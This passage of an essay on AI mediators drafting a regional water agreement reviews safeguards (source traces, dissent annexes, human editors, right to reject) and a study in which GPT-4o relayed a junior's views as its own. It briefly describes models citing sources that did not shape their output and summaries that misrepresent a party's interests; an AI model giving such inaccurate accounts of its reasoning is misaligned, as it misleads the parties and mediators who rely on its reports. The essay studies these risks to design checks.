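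**Bracketed alternatives** put rival wordings side by side, as in "the upstream towns [must] [should] leave 50 units". Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, recommend offering several options because a single recommendation can anchor people. This is a sensible inference from research on first offers, but it has not been tested with mediators. The mediator still decides which wordings appear in the brackets.

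**A source trace** would show Eastmouth which clauses came from its letter and which had no source. But a model can name a source that had no effect on what it wrote. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests for this in legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case the same, changing the law the model must apply, and checking whether the verdict changes. The river organisers could remove Eastmouth's letter and have the model redraft the text several times. If a clause that supposedly came from the letter keeps appearing, the trace is unreliable.

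**Written reasons** have the same weakness, so the parties should also get a mechanical comparison of the two versions. Amerasinghe's memorandum explained Engo's changes only after Engo had made them. A mediator should give its reasons while the parties can still object.

**Correcting predicted preferences** helps only if people do it. On Habermolt, only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion their agent had written, despite weekly emails that pointed them to an action worth checking. Correcting an agent's notes also left its earlier opinions on similar topics unchanged. A mediator should therefore ask each party to confirm its predicted ranking before the vote, when there is one short list to check.

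**A dissent annex** records objections that the main text does not accept. The evidence for it is indirect. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could help participants combine their dissenting notes on factual claims, but they have not tried it. An annex would preserve Eastmouth's account of the salt even if every later draft left that account out. But it could also give the other towns an excuse to move the salt issue from the binding clauses to the annex.

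**A human editor** can catch what a model misses. Bergen and Kraus designed their interview system so that a human mediator would review its reports before the parties met, but they warn that mediators may rely too heavily on summaries that misrepresent a party's interests. An editor who reads only the summary cannot notice what it left out. Editors from opposing sides could share the work, as penholders sometimes do, provided both actually edit.

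**The right to reject** a draft is the only safeguard that works even if nobody has found the bias. Ten of the 75 pairs in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* used it to keep their original deal. Hale and Gratch also insist that a mediator must not impose a solution. But the right to reject does not stop a draft from giving Eastmouth's neighbours nearly all the gain.

Most of these safeguards add reading, and Eastmouth's only clerk has little time for it. The mediator could attach the list of demands from the swap test to every draft and show, next to each demand, the clause that meets it or the word "none". The clerk could then check ten lines instead of reconstructing the whole negotiation.

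### An AI that spoke for the dissenter

Safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways for AI to support a lone dissenter. They placed 96 Koreans in 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led seniors to prefer safe choices and juniors to prefer bold ones. Everyone believed the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

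Each group held two 20-minute discussions, one to choose a new team leader and one to choose a contractor. One discussion had no AI. In the other, GPT-4o joined the chat and questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this private channel. The researchers expected it to make juniors feel safer.

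| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel, which let the AI present a junior's opinion as its own, backfired. Juniors with this channel typed more than those without AI, about 709 characters against 578, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors often dismissed the AI's messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This did not harm juniors when the message was the AI's own, but when it was a junior's opinion, the junior watched the group ignore it and could not defend it without revealing whose it was. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn, by which time the discussion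 might have moved on.

Neither version increased the juniors' influence much, since about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the process even though they still usually lost, so a mediator's operator should not take a minority's satisfaction as proof of influence.

Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and all were playing a role, so the exact figures are uncertain. The groups also chose among fixed options instead of writing a text. A mediator's draft is harder to ignore than a chat message because everyone has to vote on it. But if the draft reduces Eastmouth's letter to "some concerns exist", the town could end up in the juniors' position. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people approve the AI's paraphrase before it appears and having the group respond to each counterargument before it decides, both of which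 would suit a critique round.

### Whether AI should draft at all

Enríquez and colleagues would rather have AI facilitate deliberation than draft the text. They want it to translate, ask questions and show people where they already agree. They distinguish discovering a consensus among positions that people wrote from generating a consensus statement, which risks replacing human deliberation.

Their main reason is that much of the benefit comes from the discussion itself. People who have to justify their views and answer their opponents can become better informed and more willing to accept a result they dislike. If an AI hands them an acceptable text, they may agree to it without that discussion and then feel less bound by it. The authors cite an experiment by Enríquez in which extreme positions softened even though the AI only asked people to explain their own arguments. *Agora* (2026) describes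 a similar system, which uses AI to teach people how to find a consensus instead of writing one for them.

Tessler and colleagues argue for machine drafting. They cite a widely praised public reform of American kidney allocation that took 20 years, whereas the Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds. No human could combine 1,000 opinions into one, and people may be franker in private with a machine than in front of their neighbours. They would let a human facilitator edit the drafts where one is available and have the machine work alone otherwise. They accept that private mediation may build less trust than meeting in person, and that an agreement may be hard to carry out without trust.

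The line between facilitating and drafting is unclear. Enríquez and colleagues count summarising thousands of contributions as facilitation, but a summary can lose a minority's view just as a draft can. A model that only picks which human statements to highlight also has some of a drafter's influence.

The better choice depends on what the parties need. If residents meet to understand one another's views on the river, having a machine write their conclusion defeats much of the purpose. If five councils need a water agreement before the next dry summer, somebody has to draft it. Without an AI, the upstream towns' lawyers would probably do so, and Eastmouth's clerk could not check for bias by asking them to write it again with the names swapped.
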